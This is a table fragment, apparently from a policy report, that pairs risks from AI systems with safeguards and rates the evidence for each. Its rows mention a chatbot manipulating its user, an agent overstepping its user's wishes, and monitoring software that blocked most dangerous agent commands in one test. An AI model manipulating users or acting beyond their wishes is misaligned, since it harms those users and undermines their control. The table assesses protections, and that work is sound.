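| Values shift unnoticed | Friction that prompts reflection | Weak: mostly theoretical |
| A chatbot manipulates its user | Marking manipulative tactics during the chat | Promising: one experiment with 488 people, but the labels came from the chatbot's own plan |
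| A feed narrows or changes preferences | An easy, lasting option without profiling | Weak for preferences: it gives people a choice but may not undo earlier influence |
| An agent oversteps its user's wishes | Limits for each type of action, delays and undo | Mostly reasoning, with some support from a study of social media use |
| Nobody notices an agent's mistakes | Software that checks each action, with people reviewing the riskiest | Moderate for the software: it blocked 89% of dangerous commands in one company's test |
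| An algorithm treats someone unfairly | Appeal to a person with the information and power to change the result | Case histories such as Robodebt, which show the harm when appeals fail |
| Monitoring takes control from workers | Agreements with workers on what software records and how managers use it | Limited: surveys, interviews and one simulation |
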